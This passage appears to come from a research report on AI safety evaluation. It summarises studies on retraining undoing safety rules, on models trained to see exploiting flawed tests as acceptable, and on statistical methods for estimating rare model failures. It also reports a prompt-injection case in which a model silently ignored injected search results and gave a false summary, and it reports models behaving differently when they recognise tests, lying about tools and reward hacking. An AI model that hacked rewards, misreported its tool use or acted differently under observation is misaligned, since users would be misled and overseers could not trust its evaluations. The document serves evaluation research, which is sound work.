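Later training can also undo a lesson that included reasons. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model to follow a set of rules, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the models trained on the rules gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model given the same rewards without the rule training. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference.

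These rewards were an extreme test, since they directly favoured breaking the rules, and the reasons appealed to American interests, which are an odd basis for honesty or avoiding harm. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would withstand rewards for bad behaviour. Still, if a faulty reward caused the original failure, a developer has to fix the reward as well as explain the right behaviour.

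A developer also can't confirm a repair by asking the model what it believes. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented exploiting flawed tests as acceptable and useful to developers. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to exploit tests without becoming misaligned in other ways. The model endorsed the belief in many contexts, even when challenged. But after it learned to exploit tests, it became more misaligned elsewhere than a model that had never seen the documents.

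### Telling a narrow fault from a broad one beforehand

Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). They object when the failure is a sign of a broader problem, because the training is then likely to fix the symptom but not the cause, and it makes the test less useful for detecting what remains. The rule is reasonable, but a developer can apply it only after working out whether the problem is narrow or broad.

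Before training on the failure, the developer can gather some evidence about how broad it is. They can check whether the safety training covered anything like the failing situation, and can change the prompt one detail at a time, as with the helpline chatbot. A failure that depends on one unusual phrase is probably narrow. A failure that occurs across a whole format that the safety training left out, as tool use was for Claude 4, is probably broad.

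A trial on a copy of the model can provide stronger evidence. The developer picks other situations that might share the cause, tests the copy on them, trains it on examples of the original failure, and tests it again. If the training fixes the original failure, the results suggest the following.

| Behaviour in the other situations before training | After training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
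| Good | Good | The fault was local, and the training repaired it |
| Poor | Good | The fault was shared, and the training reached its cause |
| Poor | Poor | The training removed only a symptom, or the other situations have separate faults |
| Good | Poor | The training had a harmful side effect |

If behaviour is poor both times, the developer can train a fresh copy on data that targets the suspected cause but looks nothing like the failure. If behaviour then improves both in the original failure case and in the other situations, the problems probably share that cause. The advice data provided this kind of evidence for Claude. It contained no threats to the model and required no tools, but training on it improved behaviour both on the honeypots and in the wider assessment.

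The trial can't detect a side effect in a situation nobody thought to include, even when the original problem looks narrow. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. In a test of an early version, fake search results reported that Anthropic had disbanded a research team amid a scandal. The model ignored them and gave the user a false summary. In the system card, Anthropic names the training against prompt injections as the most likely cause. Anthropic's tests turned up one other omission of this kind. In a random sample of training transcripts, the company also found a number of cases in which the model ignored a suspected injection without mentioning it, while an internal feature linked to holding back one's true thoughts was active. Anthropic saw no evidence that the training had led to broader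 deception, but a developer who tested only whether the model resisted attacks would have missed the pattern.

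## How can a failure rate be measured when ordinary sampling misses it?

A developer who tests a system before and after a repair can see an improvement only if the failure turns up in the tests. Many serious failures are too rare for that, so a test that finds none may just have been too small.

### What a clean test allows

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials:

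p ≤ about 3 ÷ n.

After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 failures over a billion uses. An evaluator would need three billion clean trials to lower that upper bound to one expected failure in a billion uses.

The bound applies only to the mix of situations in the trials. In the running example, a random review of 10,000 requests contains about ten of the rare kind. If all ten pass, the failure rate for that kind could still be about 26%.

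Tests in which neither of two systems fails also can't show which is safer. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. In 2,000 runs each, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model typically fails. It took a few hundred thousand runs to establish that the fine-tuning had made failures rarer.

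Estimating a failure rate p takes more trials than bounding it. For a standard error of 10% of p, an evaluator needs about 100 failures, which takes about 100 ÷ p trials. If p is one in a billion, that is 100 billion trials.

### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. The evaluator samples from a proposal distribution chosen to make the failure more common, then corrects the estimate with importance weights. For example, a review might oversample crisis calls and give each one less weight in the estimate.

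Suppose the helpline chatbot invents a telephone number in one of every 100,000 replies to a certain question. A sample of 1,000 replies then has a 99% chance of containing no invented number. Now suppose that the evaluator has a proposal in which 10% of replies invent a number, and that each of these replies is 10,000 times as likely as it is in the real chatbot. Every failure has a weight of 0.0001, and 1,000 samples contain about 100 failures. The estimate is

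100 × 0.0001 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00001,

which is correct. Its standard error is about 9.5% of the rate. To get the same precision from the real chatbot, the evaluator would need about 11 million replies.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose the chatbot also invents opening hours in nine of every 100,000 replies, but the proposal does so in only one of every million. The evaluator wants the combined rate of both failures, which is 10 in 100,000.

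| | Invented telephone number | Invented opening hours |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the real chatbot | 1 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 |
| Probability under the proposal | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Importance weight | 0.0001 | 90 |
| Expected number in 1,000 samples | 100 | 0.001 |

The estimate is still right on average. But 999 out of 1,000 batches contain no invented opening hours, and for those the evaluator reports a rate of about 1 in 100,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.2 in 100,000. That is a tenth of the true rate. In the remaining batch, one reply with a weight of 90 raises the estimate to about 9%, 900 times the true rate.

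The evaluator could instead draw half the sample from the real chatbot. No weight can then exceed 2, which prevents the extreme overestimate. But about 96% of batches of 1,000 would still contain no invented opening hours.

Reichherzer and colleagues observed both kinds of error on coding tasks whose failures take several forms. In one task, a direct count put the failure rate at 0.012%. The importance sampling estimate was 1.3% of that rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2% of it. None of the failing programs in the direct count appeared in the proposal's batch, and the interval was narrow because it reflected only the variation among failures in the batch. In another task, one rare failure appeared in the batch, and the estimate was 11 times the direct count.

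### Random inputs and fixed inputs

A failure rate can describe how often random inputs lead to a failure or how often one fixed input does. The rate for a fixed input is called its elicitation probability, which is the probability that any one of the model's answers to it shows the failure. In the earlier notation for average error, the rate for a fixed input s is e(s), and the rate over random inputs is Σ d(s) × e(s).

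Suppose one in a million replies to random prompts is a failure. One prompt in a million might always fail, or every prompt might fail once in a million replies. If an evaluator samples 1,000 replies to each of 1,000 random prompts, the chance of seeing a failure is 0.1% in the first case and 63% in the second. With one reply to each of a million random prompts, the chance is 63% in both cases, but the evaluator can't tell which case it is.

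The right repair also depends on how failures are spread across prompts. If a few prompts always fail, the developer needs to find them, but removing individual prompts won't help if every prompt occasionally fails.

### Searching for inputs or extrapolating activations

Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating how often random inputs cause a very rare output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four methods on small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of tokens chosen independently from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish text. The models always output their highest-scoring token, so only the inputs were random. Each method estimated the probability that a model would output a particular token, which was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.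 Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution and gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target token and then apply importance weights. One samples tokens more often if they tend to raise the target's score, treating each position separately. The other walks randomly through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that produce the target only when they appear together.

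The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding a failing input. They fit a distribution to the model's internal activity or output scores on ordinary inputs, then calculate how much of that distribution would produce the target. The better method splits the internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion artificial cases. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

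Both search methods beat both extrapolation methods, and fitting a bell curve was barely better than always guessing the same number. Of the two search methods, the random walk did better than the one that treats positions separately on the larger models, but worse on the smaller ones.

Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop activation extrapolation. One example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, so a search would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. But treating the output as random immediately gives a good estimate, about one in 2^256. A serious failure with a well-hidden trigger might be similar. Training a model to lower a search-based estimate is also a form of adversarial training, so it can only fix failures that the search finds. Training it to lower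 an extrapolated estimate could in principle reduce failures for which nobody has an example.

### How much an underestimate should cost

The ranking of the methods depends on how the comparison scores their errors. Wu and Hilton used

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero costs infinitely much, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities.

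An evaluator of a real system can't make this adjustment because it requires the true probabilities, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without it, using a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The better extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, because its two parts are uncorrelated but not independent.

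Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that works toward the failure in levels. It starts with simulated internal activity, keeps the cases closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this until some cases produce the target. It then estimates the failure rate by multiplying the fractions of cases that pass each level. If a tenth of the cases pass each of seven levels, for example, the estimate is one in ten million, although the method never has to measure a fraction smaller than a tenth.

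When overestimates and underestimates are about equally bad, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the older extrapolation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates are much worse, the older method did better because it mostly overestimates. An evaluator deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept may prefer that bias. The older method is less suitable for deciding which of several failures to repair first, since its bias is largest for the rarest ones.

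Even the probabilities treated as true in this comparison are uncertain, because an event with a probability of one in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. That gives a relative standard error of about 48%. The simulated internal activity may also include patterns that no real input would produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore present their estimates as evidence to combine with other tests, not as guaranteed limits on harm. All these results come from tiny models, single output tokens and inputs that don't look much like real prompts.

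### Models that evaluators can only query

Most of these methods require access to a model's internal workings, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the idea of levels to the text of the replies instead. Their method, RareTrap, turns random numbers into prompts with the help of a small separate model, keeps the 10% of prompts with the most severe replies, and generates variations of those prompts. If it takes m levels to reach the target severity, and n of the N cases at the last level reach it, the estimate is

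0.1^(m−1) × n ÷ N.

The severe behaviour in the main tests was writing at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short prompt, which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the cases at the last level reached 20,000. The estimated rate is therefore about 0.1³ × 0.335, or one in 3,000, from 3,700 queries. The same number of random prompts would produce about one such reply on average. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3% from 1,900 queries.

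These rates are for random strings of tokens rather than ordinary prompts. Eshra and colleagues found that building the strings with a different small model could change an estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nemotron model, the rate was 54.5% when the prompts came from the model's own vocabulary and 0.93% when they came from another model's. The rates are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, as Eshra and colleagues intend, but not for predicting how often users will meet the problem.

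RareTrap also needs a graded measure of severity. Reply length provides one, since a reply of 8,000 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000, but a correct telephone number may not show how close the chatbot came to inventing one. The two commercial models' replies also varied randomly, so a very long reply could reflect an unusual prompt or an unlucky draw for an ordinary one. Eshra and colleagues found that the estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases they checked, all with open models, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

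### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a test can miss by asking each question only once. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, first taking each model's most probable reply to each request and then sampling 10,000 random replies. The most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests with both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. When sampled 10,000 times, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

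Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. They draw replies from a proposal, which is a modified version of the same model that gives harmful replies more often. They try several candidate proposals on a tenth of the requests and pick the one expected to give the most stable estimates. They also mix in the original model's probabilities so that the proposal can still produce any reply the original could.

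This method matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It estimated rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 directly sampled replies would have a 95% chance of containing no failures. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless questions, and it reduced the number of replies needed by more when the behaviour was rarer.

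The direct estimates are a weak check for very rare failures. At a rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 direct replies would contain only one failure on average. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no harmful reply in the direct sample, so they had no direct estimates to compare with their estimates of much lower rates.

An AI judge decided which replies were harmful, and its mistakes matter more as failures get rarer. Suppose the real failure rate is one in 100,000, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. Even a perfect estimate of how often the judge flags a reply would then be 11 times the real failure rate. Taking more samples would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. A judge that misses subtle harm would instead make the estimate too low.

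An elicitation probability also applies only to the exact wording of the prompt. Angell and colleagues generated 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request, without trying to defeat the model's safeguards, and found that rates often changed by orders of magnitude. For one demeaning request, Phi-4's estimated rate was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 0.15% with the worst rewording. Even if the other 24 never caused a failure, the average over all 25 would be 0.006%, about 12 million times the original's rate. Estimating the risk from real users therefore requires sampling the wordings they use, as well as many replies to each.

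### Rarer events

Angell and colleagues need examples of the behaviour to choose a proposal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) object in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding such examples may be as hard as the original problem. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, instead adjusts the proposal step by step to raise a score associated with the event. It uses a penalty to keep the proposal close to the original model, and strengthens that penalty when a few samples begin to dominate the weights.

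The score doesn't have to identify the event exactly, but it should be high for every way the event can happen. For example, an agent can't delete important data without issuing some delete command, so a score that is high for all delete commands is high whenever the event happens. It is also high for harmless deletions, but these only waste samples. A score that was high for only one kind of delete command would be worse, because the proposal could rarely sample the other kinds and the estimate could be far too low.

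Yang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. They used events whose true probabilities they could calculate or measure accurately, such as whether a particular word or word fragment appears in the next 50 tokens. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, about 1,100 samples were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. The method needed roughly 950 times less computing, including the computing used to train the proposal.

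For more common events, training the proposal can take more computation than it saves. The table shows results for five events in which GPT-2 writes three particular words in order, using the same accuracy standard.

| Probability of the event | Direct samples needed | Samples with the method | Direct computing cost ÷ total cost of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
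| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

Direct sampling needs about 3/p trials to measure the rate of an event with probability p. An estimate can be within a factor of ten only if the event occurs at least once, and 3/p trials give it a 95% chance of occurring.

The method was less efficient when the three words could appear in any order, because the proposal then had to cover more ways the event could happen. Small samples also leave considerable uncertainty. With 128 samples, estimates for the rarest single-word GPT-2 events were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true rate in 95% of runs. A true rate of one in a billion could be estimated at anywhere from about one in 70 million to one in 15 billion.

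These tests verify much rarer events than those of Angell and colleagues, but the events are far simpler than harmful replies. Yang and colleagues also knew which words they were looking for, so they could easily choose a good score. Nobody yet knows whether anyone can choose an equally good score for a failure that has many forms, including some nobody has seen.

### Why a batch can't vouch for itself

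Yang and colleagues break down the variance of an importance-sampling estimate to show where the error comes from:

variance = (μ² ÷ N) × [(1 − r) ÷ r + χ² ÷ r].

Here μ is the true rate, N is the number of samples, and r is the failure rate under the proposal. The first term in the brackets falls as the proposal produces more failures. The quantity χ² measures how much the mix of failures under the proposal differs from the real mix. It is zero only if every kind of failure becomes more common by the same factor.

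In the helpline example, the proposal produces invented telephone numbers far too often relative to invented opening hours, so χ² is about 81,000. The standard error of the combined rate is then about 0.0028, or 28 times the rate itself. But an evaluator who estimates the standard error from a typical batch gets about 0.00000095, which is 3,000 times too small. All 100 failures in that batch have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 100, the maximum possible.

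The calculation fails because χ² depends mostly on failures that the proposal rarely produces, and those are missing from the batch. During training, Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size only to adjust the penalty, and they caution that it can't prove the proposal covers every kind of failure. A high effective sample size is therefore only weak evidence for an estimate, although a low one is a good reason to distrust it.

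### Extrapolating from a higher failure rate

The method of Reichherzer and colleagues, ALE, can produce an estimate without reweighting the failures. It applies to failures that fine-tuning has made rarer, and it requires the models from before and after. It puts the fine-tuned model at −1 on a scale and the original at 0, and adds proposals at higher positions where the failure is more common. The evaluator labels a batch from one position, α, and extrapolates to any lower position, β:

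rate at β = rate at α × exp[(β − α) × slope].

The slope is how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes along the scale. ALE estimates it from how the probability of each failure in the batch changes along the scale, so the evaluator doesn't have to label batches from other positions. A preliminary scan without labels helps the evaluator choose α.

In the secret-token example, 124 of 1,024 runs (about 12%) failed at position 4.5. The estimated failure rate for the fine-tuned model would be about one in 95,000 if the slope were 1.7, but one in 37,000 if the slope were 10% lower. A small error in the slope has a large effect over this distance, and the extrapolation also assumes that the slope stays about the same throughout.

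Despite this, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, including some for rates of a few in 100,000. Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same batches by importance sampling. The table shows five of the twelve results for the coding tasks whose failures can take several forms. Coverage is the share of directly counted failures whose program also appeared among the failures in the batch.

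| Rate from direct count | Coverage | Importance sampling ÷ direct count | Extrapolation ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 11 | 0.86 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 2.9% | 99% | 1.02 | 1.16 |

Extrapolation was more accurate where the batch had missed most kinds of failure, and importance sampling where coverage was nearly complete. An evaluator can't calculate coverage without the direct count that the method is supposed to replace. Comparing the two estimates is a partial substitute for knowing the coverage. In the top row they differ by a factor of 100, which would be a clear warning, but in the third row both are much too low.

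On simpler tasks where failures take only one form, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation if it chose its proposal using a labelled trial similar to that of Angell and colleagues. Its typical error was a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation, but it needed about four times as many labels. This comparison used ALE's family of proposals, and Reichherzer and colleagues acknowledge that Angell and colleagues' proposals might cover failures that ALE's rarely produce. All the results come from one model and short pieces of code.

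### What a rate leaves out

Measuring a failure rate precisely doesn't identify the cause of the failure. If the helpline chatbot falsely claims to have checked opening hours in one of every 10,000 replies to a certain prompt, the cause could be specific to that prompt or shared with other failures. Measuring the rate of a second failure doesn't settle this, because two failures may or may not share a cause, whether their rates are the same or very different.

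Checking whether the two rates change together is more informative. A developer can do this in the trial on a copy of the model, even for failures too rare to count directly, by estimating both rates before and after training the copy on one of the failures.

The evaluator should build a new proposal distribution to estimate the failure rate after training. The old one favours the forms of failure that were easiest to produce before training, which may be the ones that training removed. If the remaining failures take other forms, the old proposal could miss them and make the training look much more successful than it was.

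## What can ordinary inputs reveal about rare failures after release?

Importance sampling deliberately makes a failure more common. An evaluator can instead test a system only on the kinds of input it will receive in use, and use the results to predict what will happen over far more of them. One way is to extrapolate from inputs that come close to causing a failure. Another is to replay real conversations before release, using the new model to generate the responses, and count the failures.

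### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the elicitation probabilities of test messages to forecast how dangerous the worst message will be in a much larger deployment.

They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

score = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. They then estimate how rare each of the ten highest scores is. With 1,000 test messages, about one message in 1,000 should score as high as the highest, and about one in 100 as high as the tenth. Finally, they fit a straight line to these ten points,

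ln(share of messages that score at least this high) = a × score + b,

and extend it to rarer messages. To forecast the worst of n messages, they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. The highest value in a large sample often roughly follows one of three standard distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line at the top end. Jones and colleagues assume their scores behave this way.

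Suppose an evaluator tests the helpline chatbot on 1,000 messages and estimates how likely each message is to make the chatbot invent a telephone number. The probability is one in 10,000 for the worst message and one in a million for the tenth-worst, and the scores of the eight between them lie on the straight line joining those two. The score then rises by about 0.41 each time messages become ten times rarer.

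| Number of messages | Score of the worst | Probability that the worst causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 6.5% |

The evaluator has probably never seen the chatbot invent a number, but can forecast that one message in 100,000 will make it do so fairly often. The total risk across messages is higher than the risk from that one. If the chatbot replies once to each of 100,000 messages, the chances for the worst 1% of messages add up to about a 12% chance of at least one invented number.

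### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on messages that ask for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 messages for each substance, and the researchers measured how likely several Claude models were to give one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 messages to forecast the highest probability of that answer among 90,000 messages, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were.

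For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test messages, which amounts to assuming a log-normal distribution. This baseline underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. The baseline does badly because it mostly reflects typical messages, and the worst messages may not follow the same pattern.

The forecasts were off by about 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Some of those errors may not matter, since a probability of 10⁻²⁰ is little different in practice from one of 10⁻²³. But a forecast based on ten messages can change a lot when the test contains a different ten.

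Two further experiments used less artificial measures. In one, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecast correctly exceeded 50% in 75% of the cases where at least one deployment message had an elicitation probability above 50% but no test message did. In the other, they varied a model's standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline.

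Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their estimated elicitation probabilities. If a share F of test requests have an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − Fⁿ.

One experiment used a random 30% of 7,725 requests to forecast the risk from the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. However, the data consisted of 309 requests with 25 rewordings each, so the random split put some version of nearly every request in both parts. The experiment therefore could not show how well the forecast works for kinds of requests that are missing from the 30%.

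### When the test lacks a rare kind of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) focus on this problem in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. Suppose that one in 20,000 messages to the helpline chatbot is in a dialect it handles badly, and that each such message has a 50% chance of producing an invented number. A test of 1,000 messages has a 95% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about five. The forecast for the worst message is still 1.7%, about 30 times too low.

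If a system's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common inputs can predict the rare scores. Forecasting from near misses works when a rare failure is an extreme version of something that common inputs already cause with a small probability, but not when the failure has a local cause that common inputs never trigger.

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast's error into three main parts:

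forecast score − actual worst score ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term.

The rank term is noise from not knowing how rare the test's highest scores are. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but it could be one in 300 or one in 5,000. On average, the highest scores are rarer than the method assumes, which makes the forecast too high. In the invented example, the average bias for a deployment of 10,000 messages would raise a forecast of 0.2% to about 0.5%. Assigning rarities differently can remove the bias but not the noise.

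The curvature term appears when the points don't lie on a straight line. The line overshoots if scores rise more and more slowly as messages get rarer, and falls short if they rise faster and faster. The occupancy term is the error from a high-risk kind of input that appears in deployment but not in the test, and it always makes the forecast too low. The formula also leaves a remainder, which can be as large as the rank term when scores have a fixed upper limit or a very long tail.

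Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. For each of the eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low at some deployment size. At each model's worst deployment size, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend as models got larger.

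These figures probably overstate how badly the method would do in practice, because they come from tests of only 44 prompts and from whichever deployment size gave the worst result. They also don't show that a missing kind of prompt caused the errors, since curvature can have the same effect. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried a similar measure of offensive replies on one of the models, with deployments ten times the size of the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. An evaluator therefore can't correct the forecasts by always adding the same safety margin.

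### Training a system to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the system rather than the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs at random into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the deployment set's highest scores from the test set, and adjust the system's parameters to make the forecast more accurate.

If training is unrestricted, a system can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one unrestricted run, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any part of an update that would directly raise an input's risk score. Updates can still raise scores indirectly because all inputs share the same parameters, so the researchers also measured the risk after training.

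Their main experiment was a game in which a small language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Their training reduced the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of almost 60 before training and less than 2 afterwards. Training the model only to leak less and correcting the forecasts without changing the model each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made leaks extremely unlikely.

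The advantage was smaller in a grid world with rare traps, where the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14 and ordinary training for higher reward by a factor of 15. After the researchers also corrected the forecasts, the factors were 52 and 26.

The first attempts failed on the toxic prompts. The forecasts improved, but the models largely stopped giving usable replies and often produced strings of asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve their ordinary behaviour had applied to the wrong part of the output. A gentler version of the training fixed this, and the model answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The gentler training also reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

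The largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion parameters, and the language-model scores covered only the first word or word fragment of a reply. A model could in principle learn to fail later in the reply instead. In the password game, they checked thousands of longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model and found 388 leaks before training and none after.

A more basic limit is that the training data must include the rare kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum knew about the optimised attacks and put them in the training sets. They tested new passwords but not new kinds of attack. Their method can make a known rare danger predictable from a small test, which is useful if a developer needs many such forecasts, but developers can't rely on it for a danger that nobody has found. Once they have examples of the rare kind of input, they can also test those inputs directly.

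### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation doesn't extrapolate. It replays a large random sample of real conversations with a model that OpenAI has not yet released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keeps each conversation up to that message, and deletes the rest.
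2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI is not yet tracking.
4. AI graders with fixed instructions count each known kind, and the resulting rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the rates with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues applied this to releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts before looking at the real rates.

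They compared the results with a test that OpenAI builds from provocative prompts, real prompts that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) cautions, as it does for the self-harm test, that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A developer might still hope that a new model's worse results on the test predict worse results in use.

Failure rates on provocative prompts often failed to predict whether the real rate would rise or fall. Across nine kinds of forbidden content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the provocative prompts in 7. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, the failure rate on provocative prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies.

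Half of the provocative prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. Their measured failure rate in that category was zero for every model, so they could not detect any change. Without that category, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the provocative prompts 7 out of 10. The simulation still does better, but the size of the gap depends heavily on extremist content.

Replayed conversations also look real to the model. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with about 99% or higher for standard tests of coding, mathematics and scheming. Models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave better when they recognise a test, so realistic inputs give a more accurate picture of their usual behaviour. Provocative prompts from real traffic may also look real, so this is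 mainly an advantage over scenarios that developers invent.

### Where the simulation went wrong

A developer could also skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation did not beat this forecast overall. For GPT-5.4, it was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 others. The simulation is therefore more useful than the overall result suggests, since large changes matter most, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

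The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Assisting violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
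| Unsafe replies about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The overall comparison depends mainly on common behaviours, because the scoring rule adds up errors over all replies. Without the category of invented facts, the simulation would have scored better overall. Rare behaviours such as unsafe replies about self-harm barely affect the result, just as rare states barely affect average training error. A developer who cares most about rare behaviours should compare the forecasts category by category.

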